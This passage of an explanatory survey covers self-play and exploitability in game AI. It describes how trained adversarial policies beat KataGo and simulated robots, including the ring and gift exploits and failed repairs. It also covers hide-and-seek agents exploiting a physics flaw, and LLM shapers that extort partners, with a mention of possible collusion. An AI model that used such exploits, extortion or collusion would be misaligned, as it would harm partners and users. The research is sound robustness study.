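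Fan and Farina's later experiments suggest that these methods can do better than the 2025 figures show. In three games of this kind, their tuned versions of the standard methods did better than Rudolph and colleagues had reported. Their noise-reducing method did better still, and it also worked in a much larger game. Without any search, the trained policy beat the poker program Slumbot by 3.3 big blinds per 100 hands over a million hands, with a margin of error of 1.9. Fan and Farina do not consider this a decisive win.

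These studies are the most direct evidence that regularised self-play finds policies that are hard to exploit, not just ones that beat the available opponents. But they only rank methods by exploitability and don't show that exploitability is close to zero in every game. The results may also not carry over to the largest games, such as Stratego, where a policy must play well in situations it has never seen and nobody can compute how badly it fails in the worst of them.

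### Success without the two-player guarantee

Pluribus won at six-player poker, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees nothing against several opponents. MacQueen's results offer a partial explanation, since small three-player poker games behave almost like collections of two-player games. Poker's rules also helped, because they forbid players to act together. The professionals in the match each played for themselves, so the match provides little evidence of what five colluding players could do.

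Sokota and colleagues applied the techniques behind Ataraxos to two games with teammates. In the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, one "landlord" plays against two "peasants" who can't see each other's cards. Finding an equilibrium can be hard in zero-sum games between teams, but Ataraxos beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by an average of 0.199 points a game. Without search, its margin was 0.152, the same as Fan and Farina report for their own agent. Its opponents were all programs, so the results don't show how it would do against expert humans.

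In Hanabi, players share one score, and each sees everyone's cards except their own. With two players, Ataraxos averaged 24.65 points out of 25 and got a perfect score in 78% of games, better than any earlier system. Teammates from the same training run can develop private conventions, such as using a hint about one card to signal something about another. A high score shows that these conventions work within the team, but a stranger might not understand them. The laser-tag agents likewise did much worse with partners from separate training runs.

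## Tests with opponents trained to find weaknesses

In games too large to compute an exact best response, testers can freeze a trained agent (the "victim") and train a second agent (the "attacker") whose only reward comes from beating it. Developers usually freeze an agent's weights before deploying it, so a real opponent could train an attacker in the same way.

The attacker's results put a lower limit on the victim's exploitability. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1, and the starting player is chosen at random, an attacker that wins 97% of its games averages 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. A best response averages at least that much. Two copies of the victim would average 0 against each other, so either could gain at least 0.94 by switching to a best response. The victim's exploitability is therefore at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. A win rate of 50% or less gives no useful limit, because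 a copy of the victim would do at least as well.

Failing to find a winning attacker proves much less than finding one, since the attacker's training may have been too short or got stuck. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) reduces this risk by training three attackers with different methods and counting only the best result, but that result is still only a lower bound on how much an attacker could gain. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), attackers averaged a reward of about 1 a round against an early version of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and less against later versions. The later versions may be harder to beat in general, or only harder for that kind of attacker to learn to beat.

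### Simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained opponents to attack simulated robots that another team had trained by self-play in contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The opponents could observe the robots' actions but not their network weights. They trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the robots.

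In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time. A blocker trained to find the runner's weaknesses stopped it 86% of the time. Instead of standing up, it lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the attacker's position from the runner. The runner now beat the attacker in 99% of games, although it did worse than before against a normal blocker. So the attacker had been winning because of how the runner reacted to seeing it. Unfamiliar behavior alone doesn't explain those wins, because opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

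The attack didn't always work. Two of the three humanoid sumo wrestlers lost less often to the attackers than to ordinary opponents. Also harder to beat were four-legged robots, whose bodies give an attacker fewer joints to manipulate.

Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%. But new attackers trained against the updated runner won at least as often as the first attacker originally had, this time by tripping the runner.

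### The attack on KataGo

These robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have reflected a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a network trained by self-play with search.

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The attacker started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

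The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

The team trained a second attacker against the patched version of KataGo. This attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the attacker took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo by the team's estimate, or 10% by a later one.

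The second attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than it needs to beat the best humans. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. That much search takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

Human amateurs beat both attackers, so neither had learned to play Go well. The second also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. These rates are too low to set a limit on exploitability, but they are evidence of a flaw. Tony Wang, one of the attack's developers, points out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top human would rank among the top 250 players, yet this attacker loses to Wang, a weak amateur.

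A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the trick against several more Go programs.

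For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 by playing ordinary Go with a two-stone head start. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes the deciding game as a contest over territory without fierce fighting.

### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers began to repair it in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. After further training, however, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

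In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs, training new attackers against each one. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat the current agent and the agent then learned to beat that attacker. The third was a new Go program that used a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board.

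| Agent | Attack | Positions the agent searched per move | Attacker's training compute as a share of the agent's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final attacker | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
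| After nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with the rule and its network receives a marker for the moves the rule forbids.

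The nine rounds produced an agent that lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had faced. New versions of the ring attack still beat it, although humans find the differences between versions subtle and the new versions are no harder to stop. The nine rounds also made the agent weaker at ordinary Go, and it lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo network when both used the same amount of search.

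These rounds also show that a failed attack can make an agent look safer than it is. In three of them, the attacker did fairly badly against the agent it was training to beat, but the final attacker beat all of those agents. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck. The agent from the last round could also seem safer than it is. With 4,096 positions per move, it lost 4% of games to one new attacker and, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, 5% to another. The final attacker won 59% at the same setting.

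The transformer played at about the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals. The attacker's high share of compute in the table is misleading, because the transformer had relatively little training and most of the attacker's compute went into the earlier attack on KataGo. Adapting that attack took less compute than training the transformer did.

A network that combines convolutional and transformer designs resisted the ring attack better in a limited test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, used positions from 24 stored games of the attack. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against a purely convolutional network and 24% of the time against the mixed one. The stored games came from an attacker trained against KataGo, so the test doesn't show how the mixed network would do against an attacker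 trained to beat it.

KataGo's developers have since released their own transformer network. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that it makes the program significantly stronger and less likely to misread complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published an attack on it yet. But earlier gains in strength did not remove the weakness, and no published repair of a superhuman Go program seems to have withstood a determined new attacker.

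### How self-play can leave such a weakness

An equilibrium policy in Go would not lose on average, so KataGo's policy was far from equilibrium. This doesn't contradict the convergence proofs, because they cover idealised versions of self-play that learn to respond correctly in every position. KataGo's network learns mainly from positions that arise when it plays itself, so training does little to correct its mistakes in positions it rarely reaches.

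An equilibrium policy also has to respond correctly to bad moves. An attacker can make a series of bad moves that no strong player would consider and reach a position in which KataGo plays even worse. This creates a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues found that such cycles become rarer as skill increases, but their evidence came mostly from standard search programs, which would not play like this attacker.

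Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play explores too little, since an agent that only plays an equally strong copy of itself has little reason to try strange moves. The first repair supports this view, because a tiny share of games with rings was enough to stop the original attacker. But lack of experience can't be the whole explanation, because in the nine rounds the agent played 18% of its training games against attackers and still failed against new versions of the same trick. An amateur needs to learn only one general lesson, to capture the attacker's small group inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger.

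So the networks also generalise poorly. KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. The transformer also lost, so convolution is not the only cause, though a much deeper transformer might do better. Ju and colleagues trained their networks on a million human games, and the convolutional one still misjudged rings, which suggests that self-play isn't the only cause either. Strong human players probably build few large rings too, so these networks, like KataGo, may have lacked experience with them.

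More search improves KataGo's defense, but slowly. With more search, KataGo beat some of the later attackers almost every time, but the original ring attack still usually won when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. The search relies on the network both to suggest moves and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine the moves that capture it.

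The evidence suggests that limited exploration created the weakness, poor generalisation made it hard to repair, and search could compensate for only part of it. Both Go teams propose training against a varied population of opponents or using regularised methods like DeepNash's, but variety alone may not be enough. In a two-player game studied in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attackers won about 94% of the time against agents from league training, which was similar to their success against agents trained without a league. They also won most games against agents from every other method in the comparison, including PSRO.

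### What 20 games of Stratego can reveal

People can find some weaknesses without training an attacker. For *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), two of the world's best players of Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, looked for flaws in three programs by playing 35 games against six copies of each. An equal share of the score would have been 14.3%. They averaged 39.1% against the weakest program, 22.5% against the next, and 5.7% against the strongest, which used search.

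In a similar test, Pim Niemeijer won only one of 20 games against the Stratego program Ataraxos, even though he could adapt between games and the program could not. According to Sokota and colleagues, the three-time world champion Vincent de Boer considered this difference a large handicap for Ataraxos.

Weaknesses can stay hidden through years of ordinary play. Many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either of the weaknesses they found. The Go expert could use the ring trick only after an attacker trained for thousands of GPU-days had discovered it.

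Ataraxos may be less vulnerable than KataGo. Stratego's hidden pieces reward unpredictable play, and strong regularisation early in training kept the policy trying many different moves, so its training probably covered a wider range of positions. But Stratego is also a far larger game than Go, so training could have missed more positions.

Chance makes weaknesses harder to spot in Stratego. Perolat and colleagues note that DeepNash lost a few games to a much weaker program that gambled on early captures with a high-ranking piece, and that even an exact equilibrium policy might lose some games this way. A tester would therefore need many games to tell a real flaw from bad luck, and a trained attacker can play millions. Ataraxos was cheap to train, so such a test would probably be affordable.

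## Training experiments in which self-interest works against the designer

KataGo failed because its training had left it far from equilibrium. Even when training goes well, agents can behave in ways their designers didn't want, because what each agent learns to do for its own reward may harm the group or rely on something the designer overlooked. Researchers have produced such outcomes in small simulated games and have also looked for training methods that lead self-interested agents to cooperate.

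### Scarce apples and aggressive agents

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues built games in which agents have to learn a whole pattern of behaviour to cooperate or defect, rather than choose a single move as in a payoff table. In one game, Gathering, two agents on a small grid collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a set delay. Each agent can also fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while after two hits, but hitting earns no points. Each agent trained its own network using the reward from the apples it collected, and treated the other agent as part of the environment.

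After 40 million steps, agents that had trained with plentiful apples mostly left each other alone. Agents fired at each other much more when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. Leibo and colleagues then paired peaceful and aggressive policies and averaged their scores into two-by-two payoff tables. Most of the tables that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each got some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never did. A designer who only wanted apples collected would have preferred two peaceful agents.

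Agents with a higher discount factor defected more, although cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma needs a high discount factor. Firing at a rival takes time now and brings reward later, so agents that give future reward more weight have more reason to fire. The policies also chose actions from the current view alone, so they could not punish a rival for defecting in earlier rounds. The threat of punishment that supports cooperation in the folk theorem was therefore largely missing.

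Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more if they are close together when one catches the prey. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behavior is harder to learn in each game. Hitting a moving rival in Gathering takes more skill than picking up apples, and hunting together in Wolfpack takes more skill than hunting alone. The payoff tables can't show this difference, since both games produce prisoner's dilemmas.

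### Hide-and-seek and the flaw in the physics

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers at OpenAI. At each time step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they earned no reward for touching them. The hiders got a head start, during which the seekers could not move.

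| Training episodes so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| About 380 million | Seekers ride boxes to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage. But the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. A seeker could climb a locked ramp, step onto a box, grab it, and ride it across the play area to the hiders.

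The reward described hide-and-seek correctly, but the simulated physics was flawed. Because the game between the teams is zero-sum, box riding is good play in the game as programmed, and better training makes agents more likely to find it. A physical robot would gain nothing from learning it. Competition also gave the seekers a reason to ride boxes, because they had no need to until the hiders had locked away the ramps.

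Baker and colleagues had anticipated another form of escape and penalized agents 10 points for going too far outside the play area. A designer can prevent only the problems that somebody has thought of.

### Anticipating the partner's next update

In these studies, no agent's learning rule took account of the fact that the others were learning too. Opponent shaping changes that. It began with Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, who called their method LOLA. At each update, a LOLA agent:

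1. Predicts the small step that its partner's learning rule will take next.
2. Estimates its own payoff after that step.
3. Works out how this payoff depends on its own policy, including the policy's influence on the partner's step.
4. Adjusts its policy in the direction that raises the payoff.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two policies' parameters, V₁ and V₂ the agents' expected payoffs, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ the slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ by δ∇₁V₁, where δ is the step size. LOLA changes it by

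δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where η is the partner's assumed step size. In the added term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains as agent 2's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns.

A simple version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how reciprocity arises in training. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, averaged over many rounds. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability a if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and with probability b if agent 2 defected. All three probabilities start at one half.

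An ordinary learner in agent 1's place lowers both a and b, because each has a slope of −0.75. But agent 1 would gain 3.5 per unit increase in q. Raising a increases agent 2's incentive to cooperate by 3 per unit, while raising b reduces it by 4. With η = 0.1, the added term is 0.1 × 3.5 × 3 = 1.05 for a and 0.1 × 3.5 × (−4) = −1.4 for b. The total slopes are 0.30 and −2.15, so agent 1 becomes more generous after cooperation and much harsher after defection. If a exceeds b by more than about 0.43 while both agents cooperate half the time, agent 2 earns more by cooperating.

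Foerster and colleagues ran the full game 50 times with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents learned policies consistent with tit-for-tat in 81% of cases, compared with 21% for pairs of ordinary learners. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. The LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 a round, and the ordinary pairs averaged −1.98. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and its partner got −1.54. An agent therefore gains by adopting LOLA whichever of the two rules its partner uses. An agent that tried to gain more by anticipating a partner that used LOLA made both of them worse off.

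The basic version of LOLA requires the partner's exact parameters, payoffs and learning rule. Because it uses the partner's payoffs, it falls outside Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem, which covers only agents whose updates ignore the other players' payoffs. Agents can instead estimate the partner's policy from its behaviour, but they then cooperate less. In a game where taking a coin of the partner's colour makes the partner lose 2 points, LOLA agents with full access took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents that had to estimate the policy.

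LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. Its method tries to make the two agents' assumptions consistent. *LOQA* (2024) describes another fix, which blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees. Later methods dropped the derivatives. They treat the partner's whole course of learning as one long game and reward the shaping agent for its total score over many of the partner's updates.

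### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied this later approach to two copies of a 2-billion-parameter language model. An ordinary learner updated after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, so it got credit for how its early moves changed its partner's later policy. Its prompt also included a running count of past outcomes.

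Two ordinary learners ended up defecting, and each earned 1 per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, it earned 3.96 per round and its partner earned 0.10. The shaper began by cooperating often, held its cooperation at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it.

This result is not an equilibrium. The partner could have earned at least 1 a round by always defecting, so its payoff was at least 0.9 a round below that of a best response. In matching pennies the shaper won 0.99 a round, although the partner could have broken even on average by tossing a coin. The shaper profited from mistakes that the partner kept making because of its learning rule, and the partner might have corrected them if the run had been longer. Still, these results undermine the assumption that training between self-interested agents ends near an equilibrium, at least when one agent plans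 around how the other learns.

Shaping can also help both players. In the stag hunt, two ordinary learners both ended up hunting hare in 90% of runs, and their average payoff over all runs was 1.30. With a shaper, both hunted stag and earned 3.96. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner did well only after Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's reward so that it was highest under mutual cooperation. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, but in the equilibrium of that game the shaper cooperates while the partner defects, because an agent that maximizes only the total will accept being exploited.

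### Cooperation from guessing who the partner is

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without building any shaping into the learning rule. The agents were small sequence models that chose each move from the full history of the game, and they were trained on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against random fixed strategies that based each move on the previous round. It had to infer from the moves what sort of partner it had.

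The agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they ended in mutual defection when they trained only against another learner or when they were told at the start what kind of partner they faced. The second result is surprising, since one might expect knowing the partner to help.

Weis and colleagues explain it by breaking the process into steps:

1. An agent trained only against the random strategies learned to identify its partner and switch to a best response within a single game.
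2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means cooperating just often enough that the partner's best reply is to cooperate, while keeping the larger share of the gains.
3. When two extorting agents trained together, each adapted to the other's pressure by cooperating more, and the weight updates then reinforced the cooperation.

An agent that already knows its partner has no need to adapt during the game, so nobody can gain by pressuring it. Agents that do adapt can be exploited by a partner that cannot be pressured, but they cooperate when the partner can be pressured too.

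Weis and colleagues tested the steps separately, and the main result held for two learning algorithms across ten random seeds. The comparison without varied partners is harder to interpret because it also removed the initial training on random strategies that one of the algorithms normally gets. They suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since these models adapt to context and train on varied data, but their own experiments used only small networks in one game.

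### An equilibrium without further training

An existing language model might also find an equilibrium just by reasoning about its partner. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves a result of this kind for agents that keep a list of the partner's possible strategies, update their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each round, draw one strategy at random and play a best response to it.

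An agent that draws a single strategy loses little expected payoff once it assigns one strategy a high probability. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most the chance that two independent draws would differ. If the agent gives one strategy 90% and another 10%, that chance is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18, and at 99% and 1% it is about 0.02. As the agents learn, their play gets arbitrarily close to play in some approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game.

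The theorem requires that the partner's true strategy is on the list and that play eventually rules out every alternative that would call for a different response. These conditions are hard to meet because the partner is also guessing and replanning, and a short list of simple strategies may not include one that behaves this way. The theorem does not apply to games such as rock-paper-scissors, which have no equilibrium in pure strategies. It also does not establish which equilibrium the agents will approach, or how soon.

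Kang tested Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, against a copy of itself in five repeated games. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, and Kang scored rounds 190 to 200 over 20 runs. The model either answered directly, predicted the partner's next move before choosing its own, or named a likely strategy for the partner so that a program could simulate possible replies to it. For the "cooperative target" scores, the prompt described a cooperative arrangement and told the model to expect its partner to follow it.

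| Score | Direct answer | Predict next move | Guess strategy and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperative target | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Cooperative target, payoffs learned from noisy rewards | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The perfect scores in the first row are weak evidence of a good result, because Kang's prisoner's dilemma counts both mutual defection, which pays each player 0, and mutual cooperation, which pays each player 3, as success. Kang concludes that the simpler methods mostly reached mutual defection, the equilibrium of the one-round game. Near-perfect cooperation required both the planning program and a prompt that named the outcome to aim for. The experiment therefore shows that the model can carry out a cooperative plan, but does not establish that it would choose one.

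Even the cooperative targets are not good for everyone. In one game, a helper supports a recipient who can work or shirk. The one-round equilibrium gives both players 0, while the target gives the helper 2 and the recipient −1. The recipient works only because the helper threatens to withdraw support permanently. In another game, two sellers take turns offering promotions and threaten a price war if either breaks the pattern. Their customers would probably prefer the one-round equilibrium, in which both sellers always run promotions.

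### Adding penalties to the reward

The penalties that Arumugam and colleagues subtract from a language model's reward are meant to steer training away from bad equilibria. Their method, Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization (SEPO), maximises

payoff − λₑ × exploitability − λ_c × collusion − λₓ × harm,

where the λs are weights set separately for each game. Exploitability is the average extra payoff that a fixed set of hostile opponents earns compared with a fair or passive one. Collusion is how often the model joins in harmful coordination with a willing partner. Harm is supposed to cover costs to outsiders, but in the prisoner's dilemma it is the players' own shortfall from the best total, and in negotiation it is how often talks break down.

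Arumugam and colleagues first trained two models of about 4 billion parameters, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, to imitate expert strategies, and then applied SEPO. The table gives exploitability before any training and after SEPO, usually at the best checkpoint.

| Game | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | No change | 5.00 → 1.25 |
| Auction | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.04 → 0.13 |
| Negotiation over one item | 0 → 2.00 | 1.50 → 0 |
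| Negotiation over several items | 0.06 → 0.14 | 0.78 → 2.03 |
| Three-card poker | 0.21 → 0 | 0.71 → 0 |

Exploitability fell in five of the ten cases and rose in four. The main results look better because they include only one version of negotiation for each model, the one on which that model did better. For Gemma's prisoner's dilemma, the text gives 0.625 and the results table gives 0.703, but neither is an improvement. Qwen's poker score of zero comes from a checkpoint partway through training. By the end of training, the score had risen to 0.85, which is worse than before training.

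Gemma's average payoff in the harder negotiation rose from 6.04 to 10.93, and breakdowns became somewhat less common. But in the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen's harm score rose from 0.15 to 0.26, even though the method penalises harm. Arumugam and colleagues do not report collusion separately.

It is also unclear whether the penalties caused any of the gains. They may have cancelled out, as they would in the pseudocode, and there is no comparison with a model trained in the same way on payoff alone. Ordinary training on payoffs could have produced much of the improvement. The exploitability scores come from the same few hostile strategies that the method used in training, so a score of zero doesn't rule out the kind of weakness that a purpose-trained attacker found in KataGo.

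### New partners and larger systems

Cooperation that depends on familiar partners can break down when the partners change. After Gemma learned to imitate expert negotiators, who mostly made reasonable concessions, hostile opponents gained 6.03 points from it, up from 0.06. SEPO reduced their gain to 0.14, so the damage was reversible, at least against those opponents. A policy that cooperates only as long as its partner does should cope better with new partners. For example, LOLA earned the highest average payoff in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against several other learning rules, though its partners did not necessarily do well too.

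Training with varied partners seems to help, judging by the experiments of Weis and colleagues, but the fixed partners in those experiments based their moves on only the previous round. Kang's agents were paired with copies of the same model given the same kind of prompt, the easiest possible partner. None of the three language-model studies paired models from different developers, so they provide almost no evidence about whether separately built agents would cooperate.

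Small environments are most useful for showing that particular rewards are enough to produce a particular behaviour. Using only two agents that collected apples, Leibo and colleagues showed that scarcity can lead to aggression even when aggression itself earns no reward. It is much harder to infer how often such behaviour would appear in a larger system. In their two games, changing the network size alone had opposite effects on cooperation.

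Short experiments can also miss a problem. Someone who had stopped the hide-and-seek training after 300 million episodes would have seen the hiders' defence working and no box riding. With much smaller training batches, the agents never developed that defence.

The language-model experiments also leave out conversation between agents, which matters in practice. Garcia Segura and colleagues' agents answered with a single token, and Kang's saw only each other's moves and payoffs. Agents that can talk could make promises and settle on a good equilibrium more easily, but they could also mislead their partners or arrange to collude.

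## Language models trained against copies of themselves

A language model can compete with itself even without an explicit game. If it writes two answers to the same prompt and trains on the one a judge prefers, each answer is a move in a two-player contest, and much of the theory of zero-sum games applies. The judge may be a human rater, the rules of a board game or a simulated customer. The choice of judge affects what the model learns at least as much as whether training reaches an equilibrium.

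### When majority preference runs in a circle

Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores.

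Some preferences don't fit any set of scores. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank answers A, B and C as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split for each pair when the real split is two to one.

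Small changes in the population then have large effects. If group 1 makes up 34% of raters and the others 33% each, A wins slightly more comparisons overall and gets the highest score. A policy that only maximises the score will always answer A, although 66% of raters prefer C to A. If the extra percentage point goes to group 2 instead, the policy will always answer B.

The alternative is to treat the choice of answers as a game. Two policies each answer the prompt, and each earns the probability that a random rater prefers its answer, with identical answers counting as a tie. The payoffs always add up to 1, so the theory of two-player zero-sum games applies. With three equal groups, the game works like rock-paper-scissors, except that the stronger answer wins only two thirds of the time. In the only equilibrium, each policy gives A, B and C with probability one third. That policy earns an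 average of one half against any rival, while a policy that always answers A earns only one third against one that always answers C. If group 1 grows to 34%, the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C shift only slightly, to 34%, 32% and 34%.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* and argue that the equilibrium reflects the diversity of human preferences better than a single answer does. The equilibrium is fairer, but it doesn't raise average satisfaction. Always answering A gives a third of users their favourite answer and a third their least favourite. The even mixture does too, but it isn't always the same third who get their least favourite.

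Voting theorists described the same equilibrium in 1965 and now call it a maximal lottery. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first applying the two-policy game to learning from human feedback.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the chance that a rater prefers the first. They also regularise the game towards a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as a quantal response equilibrium, the kind that other methods with a fixed reference also reach.

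The Nash-MD algorithm updates the current policy π in three steps, where μ is the reference policy, τ is the regularisation strength and η is the step size.

1. Mix the two policies by giving each answer a weight of π^(1−ητ) × μ^(ητ), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Compute each answer's chance w of winning against an answer drawn from this mixture.
3. Multiply each answer's probability in the mixture by exp(ηw), and rescale again.

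In the example with three equal groups, a uniform reference, η = 1 and τ = 0.1, a policy might answer A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. Mixing it with the reference gives about 48% A, 26% B and 26% C. Against that mixture, A wins 50% of the time, B 46% and C 54%. The updated policy answers A 48.3% of the time, B 24.9% and C 26.8%.

If the step size shrinks on a set schedule, the KL divergence between the policy and the regularised equilibrium after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The bound applies to the last policy, so the developer doesn't have to store old copies of a large model. But at τ = 0.1, the bound reaches 0.01 only after about 80,000 updates, and halving τ quadruples that number.

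The theorem also assumes that the algorithm can update the probability of every possible answer exactly, which is impossible for a language model. In practice, the program draws one answer from the current policy and one from the mixture. It then reinforces the first answer according to the preference model's score for it against the second, minus the regularisation penalty.

Munos and colleagues tested this on a text summarisation task, with Google's PaLM 2 model as the judge. They varied how much of the original model they mixed into the training opponent.

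| Opponent during training | Win rate against the original model | Win rate against an RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy only | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Mixture with one eighth weight on the original | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Original model only | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Training against the fixed original model produced the weakest policy, even at beating the original. Training against opponents that mixed in a little of the original worked best. The comparison with RLHF is less informative, because the two methods used different learned models of human preference and the team did not tune each method's settings. Munos and colleagues say they wanted to show that the approach works in practice, not that it is superior. The judge was a language model, so the table doesn't show what people would prefer.

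Later methods, including SPPO and INPO, apply low-regret learning rules to the same game. Another, COMAL, removes the shift caused by regularisation, and its last policy provably converges to an equilibrium of the original game if every update is exact. Cai and Zheng (2026) report in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that developers have applied such methods to large models with strong results.

### Letting users choose among several answers

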